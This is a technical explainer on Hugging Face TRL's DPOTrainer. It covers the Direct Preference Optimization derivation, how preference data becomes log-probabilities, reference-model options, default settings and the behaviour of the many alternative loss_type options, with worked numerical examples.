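# Hugging Face TRL's DPOTrainer and its preference-optimization losses

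## What DPOTrainer does in one training step

`DPOTrainer` is a class in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source Python library for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pre-trained language model into one that answers usefully. The class fine-tunes a model on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two completions, one marked as better (the chosen completion) and one marked as worse (the rejected completion). It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen completions relative to rejected ones. DPO measures both against a reference model, normally the model as it was before DPO training. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports three million downloads a month for the library, and other popular training tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on its trainers.

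### From a reward model to a classification loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After pre-training the model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce good answers. Good answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences. The SFT model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better one in each pair, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained to score answers in agreement with their picks. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly PPO, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the SFT model. This works, but it requires training several models and sampling new text from one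 of them throughout the run.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, their method beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a completion, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy (the language model in training, with weights $\theta$) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

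$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over completions that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. For any reward function this problem has an exact solution:

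$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

To see why, divide the objective by $-\beta$. For each prompt it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, a quantity to minimize. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ sums over every possible completion, so nobody can use the solution directly. But taking logarithms turns it around and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

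$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

RLHF commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of rewards counts. Both completions answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy where $\pi^*$ stood, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels in the dataset, and the result is the DPO loss:

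$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen completion and $y^-$ is the rejected one. Each logarithm is a log-ratio, the log-probability of a completion under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Multiplying a log-ratio by $\beta$ gives the completion's implicit reward, and the reward margin is the chosen completion's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. So the loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, the standard loss for a binary classifier that predicts which of two completions a person chose.

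Dropping $Z(x)$ leaves the implicit reward defined only up to an amount that depends on the prompt. This doesn't affect the theory, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions that differ only by such an amount imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. But it means that implicit rewards in the logs can't be compared across prompts, so a reward of 0.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another doesn't show that the second answer is better.

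The loss also has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model. The equivalence with RLHF holds for the optimal policy under Bradley–Terry preferences. During training, the loss is computed only on completions in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to completions the policy generates, so DPO controls drift on completions outside the dataset only indirectly.

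The gradient shows what a single update does. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

A step against this gradient pushes the chosen completion up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is near 1 for pairs that the policy orders wrongly and near 0 for pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. (The appendix of their paper prints the two terms inside $\sigma$ in the opposite order. The main text has it right.)

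### From a dataset row to log-probabilities

`DPOTrainer` accepts preference pairs as plain text or chat, with an explicit or implicit prompt. A plain-text row with an explicit prompt has three columns, such as "The sky is" in `prompt`, " blue." in `chosen` and " green." in `rejected`. With an implicit prompt, the row has only `chosen` and `rejected`, and both include the prompt text. In chat data, each column holds a list of messages, each with a role and content. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* recommends explicit prompts whenever possible. Many public datasets use other column names, which the user has to map to the expected ones before training. In Hugging Face's example, a code dataset stores its better answers in `accepted`, which has to be renamed `chosen`.

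When the prompt is implicit, TRL has to find where it ends. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* documents the function for this, `extract_prompt`, which takes the longest common prefix of the chosen and rejected texts. In chat data the prefix consists of whole turns, so the split normally falls between the prompt and the answers. In plain text the prefix can include the start of the answers. If the answers to a question are "It is blue." and "It is green.", then "It is" ends up in the prompt. This has little effect on the standard loss, since shared opening tokens have the same log-probability in both completions and cancel in the margin. It does change the implicit reward of each completion, and therefore any loss computed from each completion separately.

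Chat data then goes through the model's chat template, which turns a list of messages into one string with markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. In Hugging Face's example for a prompt alone, the string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a completion can follow directly. Plain text gets no template. Data for models that call external tools also needs a `tools` column describing what the model may call, and data for vision-language models needs a column of images.

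Next, the tokenizer converts the text to token IDs. If a sequence is longer than `max_length` (1,024 tokens by default), the trainer keeps the start and cuts off the rest. The limit covers the prompt and completion together, so a long prompt leaves less room for the completion, which is the part the loss is computed on. The collator then pads the sequences to a common length and builds the batch, with the chosen sequences in the first half and the rejected ones in the second. A batch of eight pairs therefore contains sixteen sequences. The batch also includes a mask that marks which tokens belong to a completion.

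Hugging Face's *Training customization* gives code for what follows, in an example that swaps in a different loss. The policy processes the batch and produces, at each position, a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A log-softmax converts the scores to log-probabilities, and the code picks out the one for the token that actually comes next. It multiplies by the mask, which removes prompt and padding, and adds up what is left:

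$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the completion's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the completion tokens before it. The reference model goes through the same steps with gradients switched off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes the quantity in the DPO loss as a sum over the tokens of the sequence. Because it is a sum and not an average, a long completion can build up a large log-ratio from small changes per token, which is why one of the alternative losses divides by length.

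### One pair, worked through

Each pair now has four numbers. Suppose the chosen completion has log-probability −48 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, and the rejected one has −65 and −60. The log-ratios are +2 and −5. The policy has made the chosen completion about 7 times as likely as it was and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. With β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.7, and the loss is

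$$-\log\sigma(0.7)=\log(1+e^{-0.7})\approx 0.403.$$

Treated as a classifier, the policy assigns the recorded preference a probability of 67%. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-0.7)$, is 0.33, down from 0.5 at the start of training, so the pair already has less influence on the update.

Log-ratios of −3 for the chosen completion and −10 for the rejected one would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen completion would be about 20 times less likely than before training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* reference page warns that the margin typically grows because rejected completions become less likely, not because chosen ones become more likely.

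In the example, a margin of 0.7 requires a gap of 7 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1, but only 1.4 when β is 0.5. With a higher β, the policy reaches the same loss after a smaller change, so it stays closer to the reference model.

At the start of a fresh run, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$, regardless of the data or β. By default, the trainer turns off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) in both models, since it would make their outputs differ even before the first update. The first logged loss is still usually slightly off 0.693 because the trainer logs the average over every ten steps. A mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many subnetworks, also adds a small load-balancing term to the loss. A first value far from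 0.693 under the standard loss suggests that the reference model is not the model the run started from.

### What the log contains

The names below are those that appear in the training log. All averages run over the pairs or tokens since the last entry.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| `loss` | average DPO loss |
| `rewards/chosen` | average implicit reward of the chosen completions |
| `rewards/rejected` | average implicit reward of the rejected completions |
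| `rewards/margins` | average reward margin |
| `rewards/accuracies` | share of pairs whose chosen completion has the higher implicit reward |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | average log-probability under the policy, without the reference model |
| `logits/chosen`, `logits/rejected` | average raw score on the tokens of each completion |
| `entropy` | average spread of the policy's next-token distribution |
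| `mean_token_accuracy` | share of tokens in the chosen completions that the policy ranks first |
| `grad_norm` | size of the gradient before clipping |

The log also carries the learning rate, the epoch, the step count and the number of tokens so far.

The average margin does not determine the average loss. Take two pairs with margins of 3 and −1.6. Their average margin is 0.7, as in the example above, but their losses are 0.05 and 1.78, which average to 0.92. That is higher than the loss at the start of training, even though the average margin is positive. Accuracy is only 50% here, which reveals the problem, so it makes sense to read loss, margin and accuracy together. Accuracy can begin well below 50% even when nothing is wrong, because a tie does not count as a success and nearly every pair is a tie at the first step.

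### Where the reference model comes from

Users can pass a model as `ref_model`, which the trainer uses unchanged. If they pass nothing, the reference is the policy as it was before DPO training. When a run updates all the weights, either choice keeps a second full model in memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB at 32-bit precision. The policy needs about four times that, because training also stores a gradient and two optimizer values for each weight, so the reference model adds roughly a quarter, not counting memory for intermediate results. Hugging Face shows how to load the reference model in 8-bit form, which would reduce the 28 GB to about 7. The loss then starts near 0.693 instead of exactly there, because the reference model's log-probabilities differ slightly from those of the unrounded policy.

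Training an adapter removes the need for a second model. An adapter, usually LoRA, is a small set of added weights that the trainer updates while the original model stays frozen. A new LoRA adapter has no effect until training changes it, so the base model with the adapter switched off is the initial policy, and the same base weights serve for both the policy and the reference. When someone continues training an existing adapter, the initial policy includes that adapter as loaded, so the base model alone would be the wrong reference.

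With the last option, `precompute_ref_log_probs=True`, the trainer runs the reference model over the whole dataset before training and stores two log-probabilities per pair. After that, the reference model no longer has to stay in memory. This also saves computation over the default three epochs, because the reference model processes each pair once instead of three times. The option does not work with streaming datasets or with Liger Kernel, a collection of faster GPU routines that TRL can use.

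All of these keep the reference fixed. The `sync_ref_model` setting, off by default, instead updates it every 512 steps to a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. This requires a separate reference model in memory, so it doesn't work with precomputed values or the usual adapter set-up.

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the completions as the reference model. When no such model is available, they first fine-tune one on the chosen completions, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the unknown source of the data. Hugging Face gave similar advice in an early version of its *DPO Trainer* page, telling users to start with SFT so that the data would be in-distribution for DPO.

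### Settings and defaults

A user can start a run with only a model name and a dataset. All other settings have defaults in the `DPOConfig` class. The values below come from Hugging Face's documentation for the development version after release 1.10.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| `loss_type` | `["sigmoid"]`, the standard DPO loss |
| `beta` | 0.1 |
| `learning_rate` | 1e-6, falling linearly, no warm-up |
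| `num_train_epochs` | 3 |
| `per_device_train_batch_size` | 8 pairs |
| `gradient_accumulation_steps` | 1 |
| `max_length` | 1024 tokens |
| `truncation_mode` | `keep_start` |
| optimizer | AdamW, no weight decay, gradients clipped at norm 1.0 |
| `bf16` | on, unless the user selects `fp16` |
| `gradient_checkpointing` | on |
| `disable_dropout` | on |
| `precompute_ref_log_probs` | off |
| `eval_strategy` | `no` |

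Several of these differ from the defaults in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that TRL is built on. The default learning rate in Transformers is 5e-5, fifty times higher than in DPOTrainer. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters, since only the new parameters are trained. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass, which slows training. `bf16` selects 16-bit arithmetic, but a model that the trainer loads by name still has 32-bit weights unless the user specifies otherwise. Evaluation is off by default, so the rising accuracy in a default run is measured on the training data, not on held-out pairs.

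### A subclass, and a preference for copied code

`DPOTrainer` is a subclass of the Transformers `Trainer` class, which provides the training loop, checkpointing, multi-GPU support and the connection to logging tools. TRL adds the preparation of preference data, the reference model and the loss. The `compute_loss` method calculates the loss, so a subclass can change the objective by overriding that method and inheriting the rest. Hugging Face's example does this in about fifteen lines, but it calls the reference model directly, so as written it needs a separate reference model in memory and would not suit an ordinary adapter run. Liquid AI's open-source tool Antidoom extends the trainer with a preference loss on a single token position that reduces repetition loops in reasoning models.

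Within the library, the maintainers use inheritance much more sparingly. `DPOTrainer` has a good deal in common with `KTOTrainer`, which handles single completions marked good or bad, but Hugging Face gives each trainer its own copy of the code, including the collator, instead of using a shared parent class. It argues that nobody knows which parts will stay common. For example, reward models looked essential under PPO, DPO made them optional, and they later came back as programs that check answers to math or coding problems. An abstraction built around their original form would have become obsolete twice. TRL did try an abstraction with its `Judge` class, which was meant to unify ways of evaluating outputs, but hardly anyone used it and it remains mostly as legacy code.

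The view is older than version 1.0. In January 2025 a contributor proposed a common base class for trainers that generate text during training. The maintainer Quentin Gallouédec, who later refactored `DPOTrainer`, replied in a GitHub comment preserved in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*. He wrote that the team had tried base trainers several times and found that they tended to add more complexity than they resolved. He allowed an exception where two trainers differ by as little as one method, as they do when a user overrides `compute_loss`.

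This design duplicates code, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Two of its reinforcement learning trainers match almost line for line, and the maintainers rely on discipline to keep such copies aligned. They say that, in their experience, this has remained manageable. Some mistakes still get through. The reference page for `DPOTrainer` describes its training data in one place as the types that the SFT trainer accepts, and elsewhere mentions `SFTConfig` instead of `DPOConfig`, apparently because the text was copied. Users benefit from having most of what `DPOTrainer` does in one file that they can read from top to bottom, but they can't assume that a bug fixed in `DPOTrainer` has also been fixed in `KTOTrainer`.

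## Choosing a loss_type

The standard loss depends only on the reward margin, so it doesn't measure whether the chosen completion became more likely. It keeps falling however wide the margin gets, treats every label as correct, and sums over tokens, so long answers can change the margin more. Most other `loss_type` values change one of these properties, so the usual reason to switch from the default is a specific problem with the data or the run.

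In the formulas below, $a$ and $b$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected completions, and $m=\beta(a-b)$ is the reward margin. A bar marks a log-ratio divided by the number of tokens in its completion. The function $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is the logistic loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the `label_smoothing` setting. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists the source papers with matching TRL settings, gives formulas for some of the losses. Most of the other formulas follow Zare Chavoshi's (2025) *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*, part of EasyDeL, a separate JAX training library with largely the same loss names.

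The table applies each formula to the pair from the previous section, with log-ratios of 2 and −5, and to its variant, with log-ratios of −3 and −10. The variant has the same margin, but both completions have become less likely. β is 0.1, the completions have 20 and 25 tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for `robust` and 0.001 for `exo_pair`.

| `loss_type` | Loss for one pair | First step | 2 and −5 | −3 and −10 |
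|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sigmoid` | $\ell(m)$ | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| `hinge` | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| `ipo` | $\big(\bar a-\bar b-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | 25 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| `robust` | $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.693 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| `exo_pair` | $\sigma(m)\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}+\sigma(-m)\log\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}$ | 2.761 | 1.657 | 1.657 |
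| `discopop` | $(1-s)\,\ell(m)+s\,e^{-m}$, with $s=\sigma(m/0.05)$ | 0.847 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| `sigmoid_norm` | $\ell\big(\beta(\bar a-\bar b)\big)$ | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.681 |
| `nca_pair` | $\ell(\beta a)+\tfrac12\ell(-\beta a)+\tfrac12\ell(-\beta b)$ | 1.386 | 1.234 | 1.288 |
| `bco_pair` | $\ell(\beta a-\delta)+\ell(\delta-\beta b)$, with $\delta$ the batch's mean implicit reward | 1.386 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
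| `sppo_hard` | $\big(a-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(b+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | 50 | 9 | 89 |
| `apo_zero` | $\sigma(-\beta a)+\sigma(\beta b)$ | 1 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| `apo_down` | $\sigma(\beta a)+\sigma(-m)$ | 1 | 0.882 | 0.757 |
| `aot`, `aot_unpaired` | $\ell$ of differences between sorted values | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| `sft` | $-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, here per token | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.65 |

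The `bco_pair` and `aot` rows assume the pair is alone in its batch. Loss values can't be compared between rows, so `rewards/accuracies`, or `rewards/margins` divided by β, is a better way to compare runs with different losses.

### Where the push on a pair ends

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced `ipo`, attributes overfitting in DPO to the logit transform. When the data always favour one answer over another, as they do when each pair has a single label, the optimal margin between the two answers' log-ratios under `sigmoid` is infinite at any β, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. `ipo` sets a finite target for this margin and penalises deviations in either direction.

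The `hinge` loss falls linearly as the margin grows and reaches zero at a margin of 1, which is a log-ratio gap of $1/\beta$, or 10 by default. Pairs beyond that point don't affect the update. The loss comes from an earlier method, SLiC, and the RSO paper applied it to log-ratios. PyTorch's documentation for a version based on TRL's code describes it as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO, which is a logistic regression on preferences. `hinge` makes sense when many pairs are already easy and separating them further would only add drift from the reference model.

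`exo_pair` comes from *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, which argues that DPO minimizes a KL divergence in the wrong direction. The loss compares the probability the policy gives to the recorded preference, $\sigma(m)$, with a softened label of $1-\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $m=\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is about 6.9 for the recommended $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. The loss would be infinite at $\varepsilon=0$, so the default `label_smoothing` of 0 does not work.

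The reversed direction also changes which pairs most affect training. At a margin of zero, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of about 1.7 for `exo_pair` and 0.5 for `sigmoid`. At a margin of −5, the magnitudes are 0.08 and 0.99. Badly misordered pairs therefore have little effect under `exo_pair`, which is useful when their labels are wrong but harmful when they are hard cases the model needs to learn. TRL offers a pairwise simplification of the full EXO method, which uses more than two completions per prompt and approaches PPO as their number grows.

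### Wrong labels, and a loss found by search

*Provably Robust DPO* assumes that each label is reversed with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Its loss subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed pair, chosen so that the average over random flips equals the standard loss on clean labels. Because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, the formula in the table simplifies to

$$\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

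With $\varepsilon=0$, this is plain DPO, so selecting `robust` without setting `label_smoothing` changes nothing. With the typical value of 0.1, the extra term adds a constant 0.125 to the gradient that widens each pair's margin. The loss turns negative once the margin passes about 1.55, and it has no lower bound. The correction is right on average over many labels, but it doesn't protect against training too long on the same pairs, including the mislabelled ones. `robust` suits data with a measured label error rate better than data that only seem noisy.

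A language model generated the formula for `discopop` during the automated search described in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. The loss is close to the logistic loss for negative margins and to an exponential for positive ones. Hugging Face reports that it outperformed other losses in the paper on generating positive IMDb text, Reddit summarization and AlpacaEval 2.0.

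With the default `discopop_tau` of 0.05, the switch between the two curves makes the loss rise as the margin goes from about −0.12 to 0.07. Every pair's margin starts a fresh run at zero, inside this range, so the first gradient step lowers the margin when it should raise it. Pairs that get past 0.07 separate normally, but others can settle near −0.12. A dip in accuracy at the start of a `discopop` run therefore doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong.

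### Dividing by length

`sigmoid_norm` removes the advantage of long answers by dividing each log-ratio by the length of its completion. SimPO introduced this normalization for training without a reference model, and Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used it with a reference model. BrownianNotion (2026) proposed the TRL version in *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer*.

In the example, the chosen completion has gained 2/20 = 0.1 per token and the rejected one has lost 5/25 = 0.2. The gap is 0.3, so β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.03. The loss is 0.678, barely below ln 2, although the policy has clearly separated the two answers. Tülu 3 used β = 5, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. For two completions of equal length $n$, `sigmoid_norm` at a given β equals `sigmoid` at $\beta/n$. Tülu 3's value therefore corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.1 for 50-token answers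 and 0.01 for 500-token answers.

Hugging Face's sample configuration for this loss sets only `loss_type`, so copying it leaves β at the default of 0.1. The logged rewards can also mislead, since TRL computes them from the log-ratio without dividing by length. At β = 5, the logged reward margin for the example pair would be 35, while the loss uses a margin of 1.5.

Normalization matters even more for `ipo`. The example's loss is (7 − 5)² = 4 with summed log-ratios and (0.3 − 5)² = 22.1 with per-token averages. TRL should give the averaged value. In the code shown on GitHub, `ipo` subtracts its target from a separate quantity named `ipo_delta`, and Zare Chavoshi's code divides by the number of tokens only for `ipo`. Averaging keeps the target from being easier to reach for long answers than for short ones.

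But to reach a target of 5 per token, the average token of the chosen answer would have to become about 150 times more likely relative to the average token of the rejected one. This far below the target, the squared loss is almost linear and weights every pair nearly equally. The logged loss then stays close to 25, and the learning rate and length of the run limit the drift more than the target does. At β = 1, the target would be 0.5 per token, which is close enough to limit the drift.

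### Controlling each completion separately

The last two columns of the table are identical for any loss that depends only on the margin. `nca_pair`, from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, gives a higher loss when the chosen completion has become less likely. The sum of its terms for that completion is lowest at an implicit reward of ln 2, so training raises the chosen completion's reward toward that value while lowering the rejected one's. It is a natural candidate when `logps/chosen` keeps falling during a DPO run.

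`sppo_hard` targets an implicit reward of ½ for the chosen completion and −½ for the rejected one. In the example, the rejected completion is on target, so the whole loss of 9 comes from the chosen one. The variant in which both completions are less likely has a loss of 89. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* presents the method as a game in which a policy repeatedly improves by playing against itself, using estimated probabilities of winning. TRL's version replaces those probabilities with 1 for the chosen completion and 0 for the rejected one, and a single run on a fixed dataset omits the repeated play.

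The choice between the two APO losses, from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, depends on how good the model already is. `apo_zero` raises the probability of chosen completions and lowers that of rejected ones, which fits a model that writes worse answers than the chosen ones in the dataset. `apo_down` fits a model that already writes better answers than those, for example a strong model trained on pairs from weaker ones. It lowers the probability of both completions, but lowers the rejected one more. At the first step, the loss's two terms push the chosen completion in opposite directions and cancel, so only the rejected completion's probability falls. As the margin widens, the downward push on the chosen completion becomes the stronger of the two. For the example pair, the net downward push on the chosen completion is about an eighth as strong as the push on the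 rejected one. Falling chosen log-probabilities are a warning sign under other losses, but `apo_down` is meant to produce them.

Hugging Face describes `bco_pair` in two incompatible ways. On the trainer page, the loss trains a binary classifier that maps chosen completions to 1 and rejected ones to 0, but the formula in the paper index is the ordinary DPO loss. Zare Chavoshi's code matches the classifier description, with one logistic term for each completion. Hugging Face's recipe for Mixed Preference Optimization also supports that description, because it adds `bco_pair` to `sigmoid` as a separate objective, which would be redundant if both were the DPO loss. For any value of $\delta$, the classifier loss for a pair is larger than its DPO loss, so reducing the classifier loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

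The shift $\delta$ limits how much control `bco_pair` gives over the level of implicit rewards. In Zare Chavoshi's code, $\delta$ is the mean implicit reward of the current batch. The loss rises if a chosen completion's reward falls relative to the rest of the batch, but it doesn't change if the rewards of all completions, chosen and rejected, fall by the same amount, because $\delta$ falls with them. `nca_pair` or an added `sft` term addresses a general fall in likelihood more directly.

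### Sorting across a batch

The AOT losses come from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*. They compare distributions over a batch instead of judging each pair separately. In a batch of three prompts, for example, the policy's log-probability for the chosen completion might exceed that for the rejected one by 17, 4 and 9, while the reference model's gaps are 10, 12 and 3. The first prompt is the one from the earlier example.

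DPO subtracts prompt by prompt, which gives differences of 7, −8 and 6 and an average loss of 0.671 at β = 0.1. `aot` first sorts the policy's gaps into 4, 9, 17 and the reference model's into 3, 10, 12, so the differences become 1, −1 and 5 and the average loss is 0.621. This hides how much worse the policy has become on the second prompt, because its gap of 4 is now compared with the reference model's smallest gap. The objective is stochastic dominance, meaning that the policy's gaps exceed the reference model's at every rank. `aot` therefore suits users who care about results over a whole population of prompts, but it is a poor choice where a regression on particular prompts would be serious.

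Unpaired data have no within-pair gap, so `aot_unpaired` compares the sorted log-ratios of chosen completions with those of rejected ones. EasyDeL confusingly calls this calculation `aot_pair`. Larger batches on each GPU help both losses because they represent the distribution better. With one pair per GPU, there is nothing to sort, so `aot` becomes standard DPO.

### What β means in each loss

In all the losses that use β, a higher value tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model. But the scale of β differs so much between losses that a value tuned for one is little help in choosing a value for another.

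| `loss_type` | Role of β | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `sigmoid`, `robust`, `exo_pair`, `discopop`, `aot`, `aot_unpaired` | multiplies the gap between log-ratios | a gap of 7 counts as 0.7 |
| `sigmoid_norm` | multiplies the gap per token | a gap of 0.3 counts as 0.03 |
| `hinge` | reciprocal of the gap at which the loss reaches zero | 10 |
| `ipo` | the paper's τ, with a target gap per token of $1/(2\beta)$ | 5 |
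| `sppo_hard` | the paper's $1/\eta$, with target log-ratios of $\pm1/(2\beta)$ | 5 and −5 |
| `nca_pair`, `bco_pair`, `apo_zero`, `apo_down` | multiplies each log-ratio separately | 2 and −5 count as 0.2 and −0.5 |
| `sft` | none | |

Cerebras's version of the DPO loss, which is based on TRL's, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for `beta`. Hugging Face's settings for individual papers are at the bottom of that range or below it. They use 0.1 for `exo_pair`, `robust` and both APO losses, 0.05 for `discopop`, 0.01 for `nca_pair`, `bco_pair` and `aot`, and 0.001 for `sppo_hard`. For `sppo_hard`, this puts the target log-ratios at 500 and −500 and the initial loss at 500,000. The gradients are then so large that TRL's default gradient clipping largely determines the size of each step.

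Most of the learning rates in the paper settings are between 2e-7 and 5e-6, but the rate for `robust` is 1e-3, a thousand times the trainer's default, and the rate for `ipo` is 1e-2, ten thousand times the default. These two rates reproduce the papers' experiments but are unsafe starting points for fine-tuning a large model.

### Combining losses

`loss_type` also accepts a list of losses, and `loss_weights` sets the weight of each (1.0 by default). All the losses share the same β and `label_smoothing`, which makes it awkward to combine losses on different scales, such as `sigmoid` and `ipo`. Liger Kernel supports only one loss at a time.

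The most common addition is `sft`, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen completion, which keeps that completion from becoming less likely as the margin grows. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* weights `sigmoid` and `sft` equally. Its method trains on correct and incorrect chains of reasoning, and Hugging Face describes the `sft` term as key to learning to generate the correct ones. The method also generates new pairs with the current model between rounds, which the user has to arrange outside TRL. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* combines the same two losses to stop the policy from favouring answers with spuriously high implicit reward, using an `sft` weight of 0.005 and β = 0.01.

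A weight's effect depends on answer length. If the likelihood term is averaged over tokens, as is usual in supervised training, its gradient with respect to each chosen token's log-probability has magnitude 0.05 in a 20-token answer and 0.002 in a 500-token one. For the DPO term, the magnitude is $\beta\sigma(-m)$ per token whatever the length, or 0.033 for the example pair. With equal weights, `sft` can therefore outweigh the DPO term on short answers and have little effect on long ones.

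Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for models that reason about images, combines `sigmoid`, `bco_pair` and `sft` with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0. The `sigmoid` term (DPO) trains the model to distinguish the better answer, the `bco_pair` term (a classifier) to judge whether an answer is good in itself, and the `sft` term (likelihood) to produce the preferred answer. InternVL2-8B trained this way scored 67.0 on MathVista, 8.7 points higher than before and close to the score of a model ten times its size. The paper also introduced a new preference dataset, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. On the example pair, the MPO loss is 2.94, including 2.4 from the `sft` term, and the first logged value will be far from 0.693.

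### Switches that modify a loss

`f_divergence_type` changes how the loss measures drift from the reference model. DPO's log-ratio comes from the reverse KL divergence that RLHF uses to penalize drift. If the penalty is instead the average of some convex function $f(u)$ under the reference model, with $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the same derivation gives an implicit reward of $\beta f'(u)$, again up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. For the forward KL divergence, $f'(u)=-1/u$, and the margin of the example pair rises from 0.7 to 14.8 because the rejected completion is 150 times less likely than under the reference model. The loss is almost flat at that margin, so training does little to make the rejected completion even less likely.

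The other choices are `js_divergence` and `alpha_divergence`, which has its own coefficient. The setting works with the loss types `sigmoid`, `sigmoid_norm`, `hinge`, `ipo`, `exo_pair`, `robust`, `discopop` and `sft`. With any other loss type, TRL rejects a non-default value.

`use_weighting` addresses data that the policy would not have written itself. Following the paper *WPO*, it multiplies the loss of each pair by a weight for each completion:

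$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, so text typical of the policy gets a weight near 1. In the example, the tokens of the two responses have average log-probabilities of −2.4 and −2.6. If the logarithm of the denominator averages −1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.20, and the pair's loss is multiplied by their product, 0.05. The switch can therefore slow training considerably on a dataset written by other models. The switch is not available for the AOT losses.

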